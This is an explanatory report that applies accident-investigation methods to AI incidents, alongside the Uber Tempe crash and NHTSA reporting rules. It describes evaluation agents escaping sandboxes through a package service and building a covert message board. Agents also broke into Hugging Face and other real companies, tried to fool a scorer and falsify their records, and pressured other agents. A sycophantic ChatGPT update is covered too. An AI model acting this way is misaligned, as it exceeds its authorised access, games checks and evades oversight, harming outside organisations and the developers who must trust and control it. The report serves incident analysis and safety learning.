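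There is a good case for naming the operator in the probable cause statement, because the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. But the board's evidence also shows that Uber should have expected an operator to lose attention. The statement doesn't mention the disabled Volvo systems, the clearest bypass in the case, which appear only in the detailed findings.

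Uber suspended the operator after the crash and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Her conduct was serious, but the criminal case left the company's decisions largely unexamined.

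Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car, kept Volvo's systems on, ended action suppression and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also set up a separate safety department. Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, two years later.

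### Crash reporting rules in 2026

The NTSB can only recommend changes to the rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current rules are in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. They cover prototypes with a safety operator on board, so a crash like the one in Tempe would have to be reported.

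A company named in the order must report a crash on a public road if the automated system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before it. The deadline depends on the severity:

- Within five days of learning of the crash, if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or a vehicle needed towing.
- By the 15th of the following month, for other crashes that caused property damage probably worth more than $1,000. Cheaper damage counts too if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

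The towing criterion and the monthly reports apply only to automated driving systems, not to driver assistance that a person must constantly supervise. Companies that fail to report fully and truthfully face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect these reports. The previous approval, granted in March 2023, was for three years. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA asked to have the approval reinstated and left the order unchanged. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

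Companies do not have to report near misses, because NHTSA decided that requiring this would create too much extra work for industry. The federal data would therefore omit a case in which an operator looks up from a phone just in time to prevent a crash, although such cases could reveal a weak safety check before anyone is hurt. Even after a crash, the public may not learn that a company had bypassed a check. NHTSA intends to publish most of what companies submit, but a company can ask it to keep the written account of the crash confidential, and that account is where the company would most likely mention that it had switched off a backup braking system.

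## Missed alerts and a partial repair in the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs at least three times in the seven weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas Uber's managers seldom watched the videos that would have shown them operators on their phones. OpenAI's staff investigated at least two of the three warnings and made a substantial repair after the last one. But testing continued or soon resumed each time, and OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible for the attack until a week after it ended.

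Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The company asked outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But it was writing about its own conduct and under legal pressure, as Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it earlier that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

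### A hacking test without the usual safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task identifies a software flaw that the agent must exploit to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. It ran both models without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, to measure the most they could do. This bypass was authorised, and the sandbox was the main safeguard compensating for it. Staff had tested and validated it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report.

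Two other safeguards that OpenAI provides for customers were missing. One is a set of standing instructions for the model to stay within bounds, and the other is a second model that reviews risky actions before they run.

OpenAI also had software that searched agents' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run on these evaluations, so no monitor was checking the reasoning of agents whose other restraints were off. OpenAI had focused the software on employees' use of coding agents, though according to the companion post it also covered many training runs. Neither document explains why OpenAI left evaluations out, so it is unclear whether this was a bypass, in which someone chose to exclude them, or a design failure, in which nobody thought to include them.

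The sandbox had no direct internet connection. OpenAI let agents request extra software packages when they needed them from its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Many agents used the same copy, which could reach the internet to fetch packages. The sandbox therefore relied on this one service to keep agents away from both the internet and each other, but Greenblatt and his fellow investigators understood that JFrog had not specifically designed it to hide one user's activity from another.

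### Three warnings and a restart

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed for its task. It left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service.

Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what the team concluded or whom it told. The technical report records no action in response.

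Agents gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June. The next day, a security monitor raised an alert because agents were scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop. They apparently missed the administrator rights, since OpenAI first mentions responders finding evidence of them eight days later.

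The agents kept working, and late on 4 July their heavy use of the package service caused an outage. After a further alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had administrator-level control. They took the service offline the same day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the early hours of 6 July, they had a rebuilt copy running. They had removed a login that many agents shared, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day.

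The repair was fast and mostly sensible, and the first signs were good. Later on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed.

But the repair was incomplete. It closed the routes that responders knew about, but left the agents with a service in which they could look for others. It also left the research model unchanged. Rebuilding the service wiped the old messages, but the model had been trained while the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels like this one, and thinks this probably helped the model come up with the idea of a message board more readily during the test.

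The leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents were not considering that second problem. OpenAI writes that they were not yet aware of the board, or of "the significance of the inter-agent communication activity".

OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The earliest run in Greenblatt's collection of transcripts began at about 21:00 UTC that evening. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached an outside website, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

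### The break-in and its discovery

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next day, agents used the credentials together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, first to read secrets from its servers and then to run their own commands. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several parts. By the time the attack ended on 13 July, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also misused a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company, and a user's account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name.

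OpenAI did not know about the attack, so it took no deliberate action to stop it. Activity fell sharply at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Greenblatt and his colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

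OpenAI discovered what was happening after agents attacked its own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security monitor flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the companies might have taken much longer to make the connection.

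### Broken tasks, a shared login and rewards for cheating

The incident began with faults that any AI developer might have. Some tasks in ExploitGym cannot be solved as intended, because the named flaw doesn't let an attacker get the hidden data. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

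The test's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit with the intended flaw, and many agents concluded that theirs was one of them. Other tasks that no model has solved may just be very hard. Agents had little need for a message board if they could solve their tasks, but they had been trained to keep trying when they couldn't, and some had large enough budgets to run for days. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason more.

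Impossible tasks had also caused trouble in training. The note of 12 May came from an agent whose task depended on a file it could not reach. Four days earlier, another agent had tried to break into the package service because its task referred to online documents and it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but it says occasional misconfigurations are hard to avoid in such large training runs.

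OpenAI made a more familiar mistake by giving many agents the same login for the package service. The agents could use it to leave and read notes without exploiting any flaw, and in June they used it as their starting point for gaining administrator rights. A shared login also makes it harder to tell which agent did what, which was one of the risks that OpenAI's network controls were supposed to address.

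Training had also reinforced the research model's use of workarounds. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by studying its responses, without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no control for this. The agent took over the computer that ran the website, and training rewarded it for finishing the task.

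After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning from one of the model's training runs and found that such probing had become more common as the run went on. The evidence was in the transcripts during training, but OpenAI had not yet measured the trend.

### What the agents were trying to do

The outside review by METR and Redwood Research gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times.

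Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. That rate applies only to agents that had already found an unauthorised channel and stayed on it. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never used the board.

The transcripts suggest that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer they expected to check their methods worked, so that they could fool it. News reports generally described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, and OpenAI's technical report also presents the agents as looking for solutions online. But within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. Their instructions said that they would fail if they used anything other than the named flaw, and they had taken the paper that describes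 ExploitGym to mean that a scorer would check their methods. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions to fool the scorer.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted their answers on 8 July and received full marks, and according to the companion post, the attack did not improve their scores. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive. The wording of the instructions also matters, because they threatened a penalty that OpenAI was not enforcing. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt.

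Many agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their task. One reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI concludes that its agents were not consistently wary of goals from other agents.

The group also influenced how each agent approached its own task. Some agents acted as recruiters, pressing agents that had little budget left to sacrifice their own results by running experiments that would probably ruin them but inform the rest of the group. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. An investigator who read only one transcript would often miss the reason for an agent's action because it was in another agent's message.

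The outside review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so any analysis of the human decisions has to rely mainly on the company's own account.

### A worked CAST analysis

A CAST analysis of this case needs a control structure with the agents at the bottom. The sandbox, network rules and package service limited what the agents could reach, and the tasks, instructions and scoring defined their goals.

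One level up, research staff chose the tasks, set the budgets and launched the runs. They received scores and could look up transcripts, but they got no alerts about the agents' reasoning. On-call security staff could see the agents' activity through a separate monitor of networks and accounts. They could advise stopping a run or take a system offline, and they should have passed important findings to the leaders responsible for detection and response. Those leaders were below senior management, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group that assesses whether safeguards are adequate) and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

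The table applies CAST's questions to each controller. It includes the agents because they controlled their own tools and acted on their understanding of how the test worked.

| Controller | Responsibility | Picture of the situation | Missing feedback | Why the decision seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff running ExploitGym | Choose tasks, budgets and safeguards | The sandbox would hold agents that had no classifiers | Alerts from chains of thought; a list of broken tasks | A test of ability needs agents that don't refuse, and staff had tested the sandbox |
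| Team that saw internet access in late May | Not stated | Probably ordinary cheating in training | Perhaps how far the message board had spread | Cheating is common in training, and OpenAI regularly patches it |
| On-call staff on 27 June | Assess the alert and advise on stopping the run | Probably a hacking test behaving like one | The agents' administrator rights; perhaps the sighting in May | Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack |
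| Response leaders, 5 to 7 July | Contain the damage and repair its cause | Agents had exploited a flaw in one service | The existence and significance of the message board | Responders had rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about |
| Agents | Solve each task with the named flaw | A scorer would check how they got the answer | The fact that no such check existed; a safe way to give up | Training had rewarded workarounds |

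Much of the third and fifth columns is inference, because the technical report contains essentially nothing about what OpenAI's employees were thinking, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. A full CAST investigation would interview the employees.

**The on-call decision.** The advice of 27 June is the hardest to explain, because the responders already knew about the message board and the route to other systems. They had investigated the alert and traced it to the right test, so it would be unfair to record the monitor's state as "alerting but ignored". They seem to have misjudged what the alert meant. A network scan in an ordinary office is an obvious sign of an intruder, but in a hacking test it can look like an agent doing its job. ExploitGym agents were supposed to attack the program in their task, not OpenAI's network. An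 investigator should find out whether the on-call staff had a written list of what the agents were allowed to touch.

The alert came on a Saturday and the outage on the following Saturday, the Fourth of July. OpenAI doesn't say who was on call, whether any of them understood both model behaviour and security, or whether the holiday made a difference.

The response leaders' decision to repair and restart is easier to defend. If a flaw in one service had let some agents take it over, fixing the flaw and rebuilding the service was reasonable. But OpenAI's own responders had found the message board eight days earlier. An investigator would want the record from 27 June to see how serious the staff thought the activity was and who received their findings, and would also want to know whether anyone from that weekend took part in the response on 5 July.

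OpenAI does not say who approved the restart on 7 July or what conditions they had to meet. The companion post says only that evaluations resumed with the repairs in place, so readers cannot tell whether the company relaxed an existing release gate for restarting or had none. Its new response rules are meant to settle who can stop a run and approve a restart, which suggests that this was not clear enough in July.

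The most serious structural weakness was that the people who had seen agents communicating were not the people deciding what to repair. Each report also seems to have led to a question about computer security, such as whether a service was safe to use. Nobody appears to have investigated why agents with separate tasks were cooperating. OpenAI partly acknowledges this when it says agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident.

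Two apparently separate barriers also depended on the same software, the package service, which failed both to keep agents apart and to keep them off the internet. The technical report now recommends independent controls, so that a failure in one does not disable another.

The analysis has less detail about senior leadership. OpenAI says that its established governance processes, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, covered the investigation and the repairs. The company does not say what either body knew before July, or whether anyone senior was pressing for results from the research model. A company's own account can easily stop at on-call staff and their immediate leaders. An outside investigator with access should also examine the levels above them, as the NTSB did when it examined Uber's safety management as well as its operator.

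### Bad luck or a failure of response

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. All three contributed, but the combination is hard to call rare in this test. At least a fifth of the tasks were ones that no model had solved, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The same training run could encourage both persistence and improvised communication, so the two were not independent.

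The phrase comes from a chapter about the models, and it would be unfair to read it as OpenAI's whole explanation. Another chapter lists unexpected coordination between agents, previously unknown software flaws and indirect routes through the network as causes. Neither list includes the decision to let the run continue on 27 June or the decision to restart on 7 July.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post from the same day is more direct and says they "should" have. The post also lists weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to and escalated early warnings among the causes of the incident, but it gives few details. OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signals when it published both documents.

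Critics focus on these decisions. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, emphasise that the company had known since late May that its models were reaching the internet. Forlini calls the monitoring inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, argue that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, and they find the limits of the outside investigation even more alarming than its findings. Mowshowitz, the harshest of these critics, considers the failure to pass on what staff had seen the worst part of the affair and proof of a broken security culture.

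The dates alone are strong evidence that the response failed. The attack on Hugging Face came about six and a half weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the on-call advice. This judgment may partly reflect hindsight, since OpenAI does not say how many harmless alerts its staff were also handling. But an agent using the internet without permission had already defeated the test's main safeguard, and a responder could have recognized that without foreseeing the attack.

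The claim about culture is plausible. Staff may have seen so many agents cheat without serious harm that an escape from the sandbox looked like one more case, which would be an example of normalization of deviance. OpenAI describes cheating as a long-standing problem that it works on constantly, which is consistent with this explanation. But to establish it, an investigator would need records of earlier escapes and evidence that staff had gradually become more willing to tolerate them.

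The response on 5 July suggests that some people at OpenAI cared. Responders took the service offline within a day, saved the evidence and told the service's maker about the flaw. But the 5 July warning was the only one of the three that came with an outage, which disrupted other people's work. The evidence of a compromise was also stronger by then, and that alone may explain the response. The internal messages from late May and 27 June would show whether staff had judged the earlier signs harmless or had not known whom to tell.

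## One misconfigured test environment used by several AI companies

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking tests on 23 July and stopped the tests the same day. By 24 July it had found that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The tests all used environments from Irregular, an Israeli security firm that tests models for AI companies before release. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google had also attacked real systems during Irregular's tests.

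### What Anthropic found

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional business's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its public products. Anthropic relied on isolation from the internet instead. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did, and neither company knew, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

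Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six of them, involving three incidents, the earliest in April. This search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and reports finding no other cases as serious.

Four of the seven runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and affected the same company, whose web address happened to match the name of the invented target. The model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise and continued.

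Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security firm's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded the target was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

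The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the others went unnoticed for about three months. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. PyPI's security software removed the malicious package within an hour, but nobody traced it to a test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. This was a poor way to find something that happened in only six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample, for example, would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six. Trying to reach an outside address before each test would have worked much better, because the connection was open whether or not a model used it.

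### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been affected too. In a post on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a model had broken into a real website with the same name as the invented target, then found and used credentials for operating the site.

Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) and other news organisations that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular".

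Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, guessing a password in one run and using exposed credentials in two others. Irregular informed Google in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

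Google said it had not needed to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This is hard to accept, because the isolation had failed and Gemini stopped only after it had entered the systems of all three companies. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. Staying silent would also have kept useful information from other developers. Anthropic, for example, found its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed a quite different one.

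### Why nobody checked the isolation

This was a common-cause failure because an error at one contractor removed the same protection from four competitors' tests. Differences in the companies' models, staff and safety policies gave little protection against a fault in an environment they all used. Anyone who treated the companies' precautions as independent would have underestimated the risk, as in the earlier beta-factor example.

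The mistaken belief that the environment was offline also weakened several checks within each test. Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems were out of bounds, a restriction that would have seemed unnecessary if the model could not reach any outside systems. Staff had less reason to watch for outside traffic. The model had also been told that the environment was offline, which gave it a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

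None of the companies has published an agreement showing who had to confirm the isolation, so the reasons nobody did are partly inferred. An AI company could have assumed that Irregular had checked, since Irregular was the specialist and had built the environment. Irregular's staff could have assumed that the customer had approved the setup, or that an open connection was deliberate, since the firm considers internet access essential for some realistic tests.

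Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* proposes a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers, which suggests that the old process allowed such assumptions. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation.

Thousands of uneventful runs would have reinforced the assumption that the environment was sealed. Most models attacked only the simulated target, so their results looked the same as they would have in a sealed environment.

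### Irregular's explanation

In an account published in August, Irregular said it normally checks whether an invented company name is already in use, but had missed a little-known real domain. It usually had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which could involve thousands of simulations. The attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. They were also hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to make.

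The Record reported that the post added nothing to earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents. In November 2026, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure. According to Bloomberg, he said that "the isolation guards were not set up as they were intended" for the tests and that the firm had fixed the problem in a day. Bloomberg noted that he had disclosed few technical details.

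Time pressure could explain the original mistake, but it doesn't explain as well why the problem lasted so long. Claude reached the internet from one of Irregular's tests in January, and Gemini did so in May. Irregular had at least three months between those tests to discover that its isolation was unreliable.

Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario, which may mean that only one exercise was badly configured. Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. If so, there was probably a weakness in how Irregular set up its tests generally, and an investigator should also examine the environments with no known break-ins. The configuration files for each test should settle the disagreement.

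### Operational failure and model behaviour

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. By 31 August it no longer believed operational problems were the whole cause. In September it withdrew the July assessment, saying it had relied too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

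The best evidence for the change comes from Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In the original run, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Researchers then showed the same outputs, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently while pursuing its task.

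Researchers also reran the model from points in the transcript after adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility more often but continued at about the same rate. It abandoned its original plan only when the researchers added a line stating that the system was live. Anthropic concludes that the model showed biased reasoning and recklessness. However, the reruns started partway through the task, when the model's earlier actions may already have made it more likely to continue.

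A training decision may have contributed. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. Staff found the second version more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so the company chose it. Anthropic now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse.

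Irregular argues that the incident with the matching name shows nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. The weak protection explains why the models succeeded, but not why several continued after seeing signs that the site was real. Even so, Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. The open connection therefore made the incidents possible, and the models' behaviour determined how much harm followed.

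### A worked AcciMap

The table below shows an AcciMap from the highest level to the lowest. The third column replaces the arrows an investigator would draw.

| Level | Decision or condition | What it influenced | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and government | No documented contribution before the tests | Unknown | None |
| AI companies | Ran models without classifiers to measure their full ability | Made isolation the main protection | Strong: OpenAI and Anthropic both confirm it |
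| AI companies | Anthropic relied on the environment's configuration and reviewed only samples of transcripts | Let the open connection go unnoticed | Strong: Anthropic admits it |
| AI companies | Anthropic left some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training | Probably made the model more likely to persist | Moderate: later experiments support it |
| Contractor | Worked to short deadlines, with unclear agreements about setup | Made a missed check more likely | Moderate: Irregular's own account |
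| Test staff | Did not set up isolation as intended and missed a real domain name | Left real systems within reach | Strong on the errors, weak on the reasons |
| Environment | Had an open connection while the prompt denied it | Gave models a false picture of their targets | Strong: several companies agree |
| Model behaviour | Attacked real systems, sometimes despite evidence that they were real | Caused the break-ins | Strong on the actions, weaker on the reasoning |

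The most important uncertainty on this map is who set the deadlines. If the AI companies demanded results within 72 hours to meet their release dates, the map should have an arrow from them to Irregular, and they share responsibility for the time pressure. If Irregular offered a fast service to win business, the pressure began with the contractor. Contracts and dated test requests could show which happened.

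The map also shows why blaming the test staff would be inadequate. They made the immediate errors, but replacing them would not have fixed two other problems. Anthropic had allowed one setting to become its main barrier, and neither company had a reliable way to discover that the setting was wrong.

The row for regulators is almost empty because there is no good evidence to put in it. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards. The questions are useful, but the letter was sent after the tests and cannot have influenced them. An investigator would need to find out which rules, if any, covered contractors at the time.

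### The UK AI Security Institute's deliberate internet access

On 25 July, two days after Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a test with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI, a government body that evaluates frontier models, wanted agents to be able to download tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. It had disabled the classifiers, as is usual in such tests.

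The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but they also created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and sent deceptive emails to real people. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub credential that Mythos 5 had left in public view.

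AISI had chosen not to isolate the test environment. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. The missing check was a clear and enforced limit on what agents could do online, rather than isolation. The test apparently never had such a limit, so this was a design failure rather than a bypass.

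AISI's monitoring worked better than Irregular's or Anthropic's. It detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began. Staff contained the activity within about an hour, but too late to prevent contact with real people.

The AISI test also makes it harder to blame the Irregular incidents entirely on the false statement in the prompt. AISI gave its agents real internet access for a legitimate purpose, and they still misused it. But the agents may have thought that some of the people they contacted were simulated, so comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

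Lahav and AISI argue that realistic tests may need controlled internet access. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had nevertheless cut off all internet access for the models it tests. That prevents a repeat of the same accident but may make some dangerous abilities harder to measure.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four incidents. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. The outside investigators at OpenAI spent six days there.

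According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. Both questions matter here because Anthropic looked for a root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no definitive one.

As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents. Eight weeks of work starting at the September announcement would have ended in November, but Anthropic did not give a start date, and the work may have been extended. METR published a report on 5 November about Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from the hacking inquiry.

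The terms Anthropic has described cover its own transcripts and employees, but the configuration error occurred at Irregular. Unless Irregular also provides records and lets its staff talk to METR, the inquiry may explain the models' behaviour but not establish who should have checked the connection.

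## Shortened evaluations and relaxed release gates

The companies that used Irregular's test environments did not know that a check had failed. A release decision is usually easier to investigate, because identifiable people make it on a known date with specific test results available. The decision can go wrong if they lack a result they need because staff ran a test late, cut it short or never built it. It can also go wrong if they disregard a result they have or a rule they are supposed to follow.

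A company that lacked a test result before a launch needs more time or a better test. If it had the result and set it aside, more testing would probably not have helped, and it has to review who can stop a launch and on what grounds. OpenAI made both mistakes with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The later account raises concerns about users' mental health but describes no specific injury.

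OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with a set of reward signals and making high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

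Before the launch, the update went through several checks:

- Tests on fixed sets of questions, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for problems such as deception, but it used them more to track progress than to stop a release.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some worried about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy.
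- A small number of users tried the new version alongside the old one, and they seemed to like it.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophantic behavior. Researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a launch test. The gap was therefore partly a design failure and partly the deferral of a check for a known problem.

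The user trial was also a weaker check than it looked, because its results depended partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which the model had been trained to earn. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial for the same reason. OpenAI does not draw this connection itself and says only that its trials lacked the right signals.

Managers at OpenAI launched the update because the numbers from trial users were good, despite a vague worry from experienced testers. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The launch broke no rule, because a tester's impression could not block it. The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and its account does not include how often testers had been uneasy about the earlier ones. The April complaint justified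 a delay if it was the testers' first, but it was weak evidence of a problem if they had complained every time.

OpenAI reversed the launch quickly, and its ability to roll back the model worked as a safety check. Staff watched early use for two days and could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

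The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials looked good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### Grok in May and July 2025

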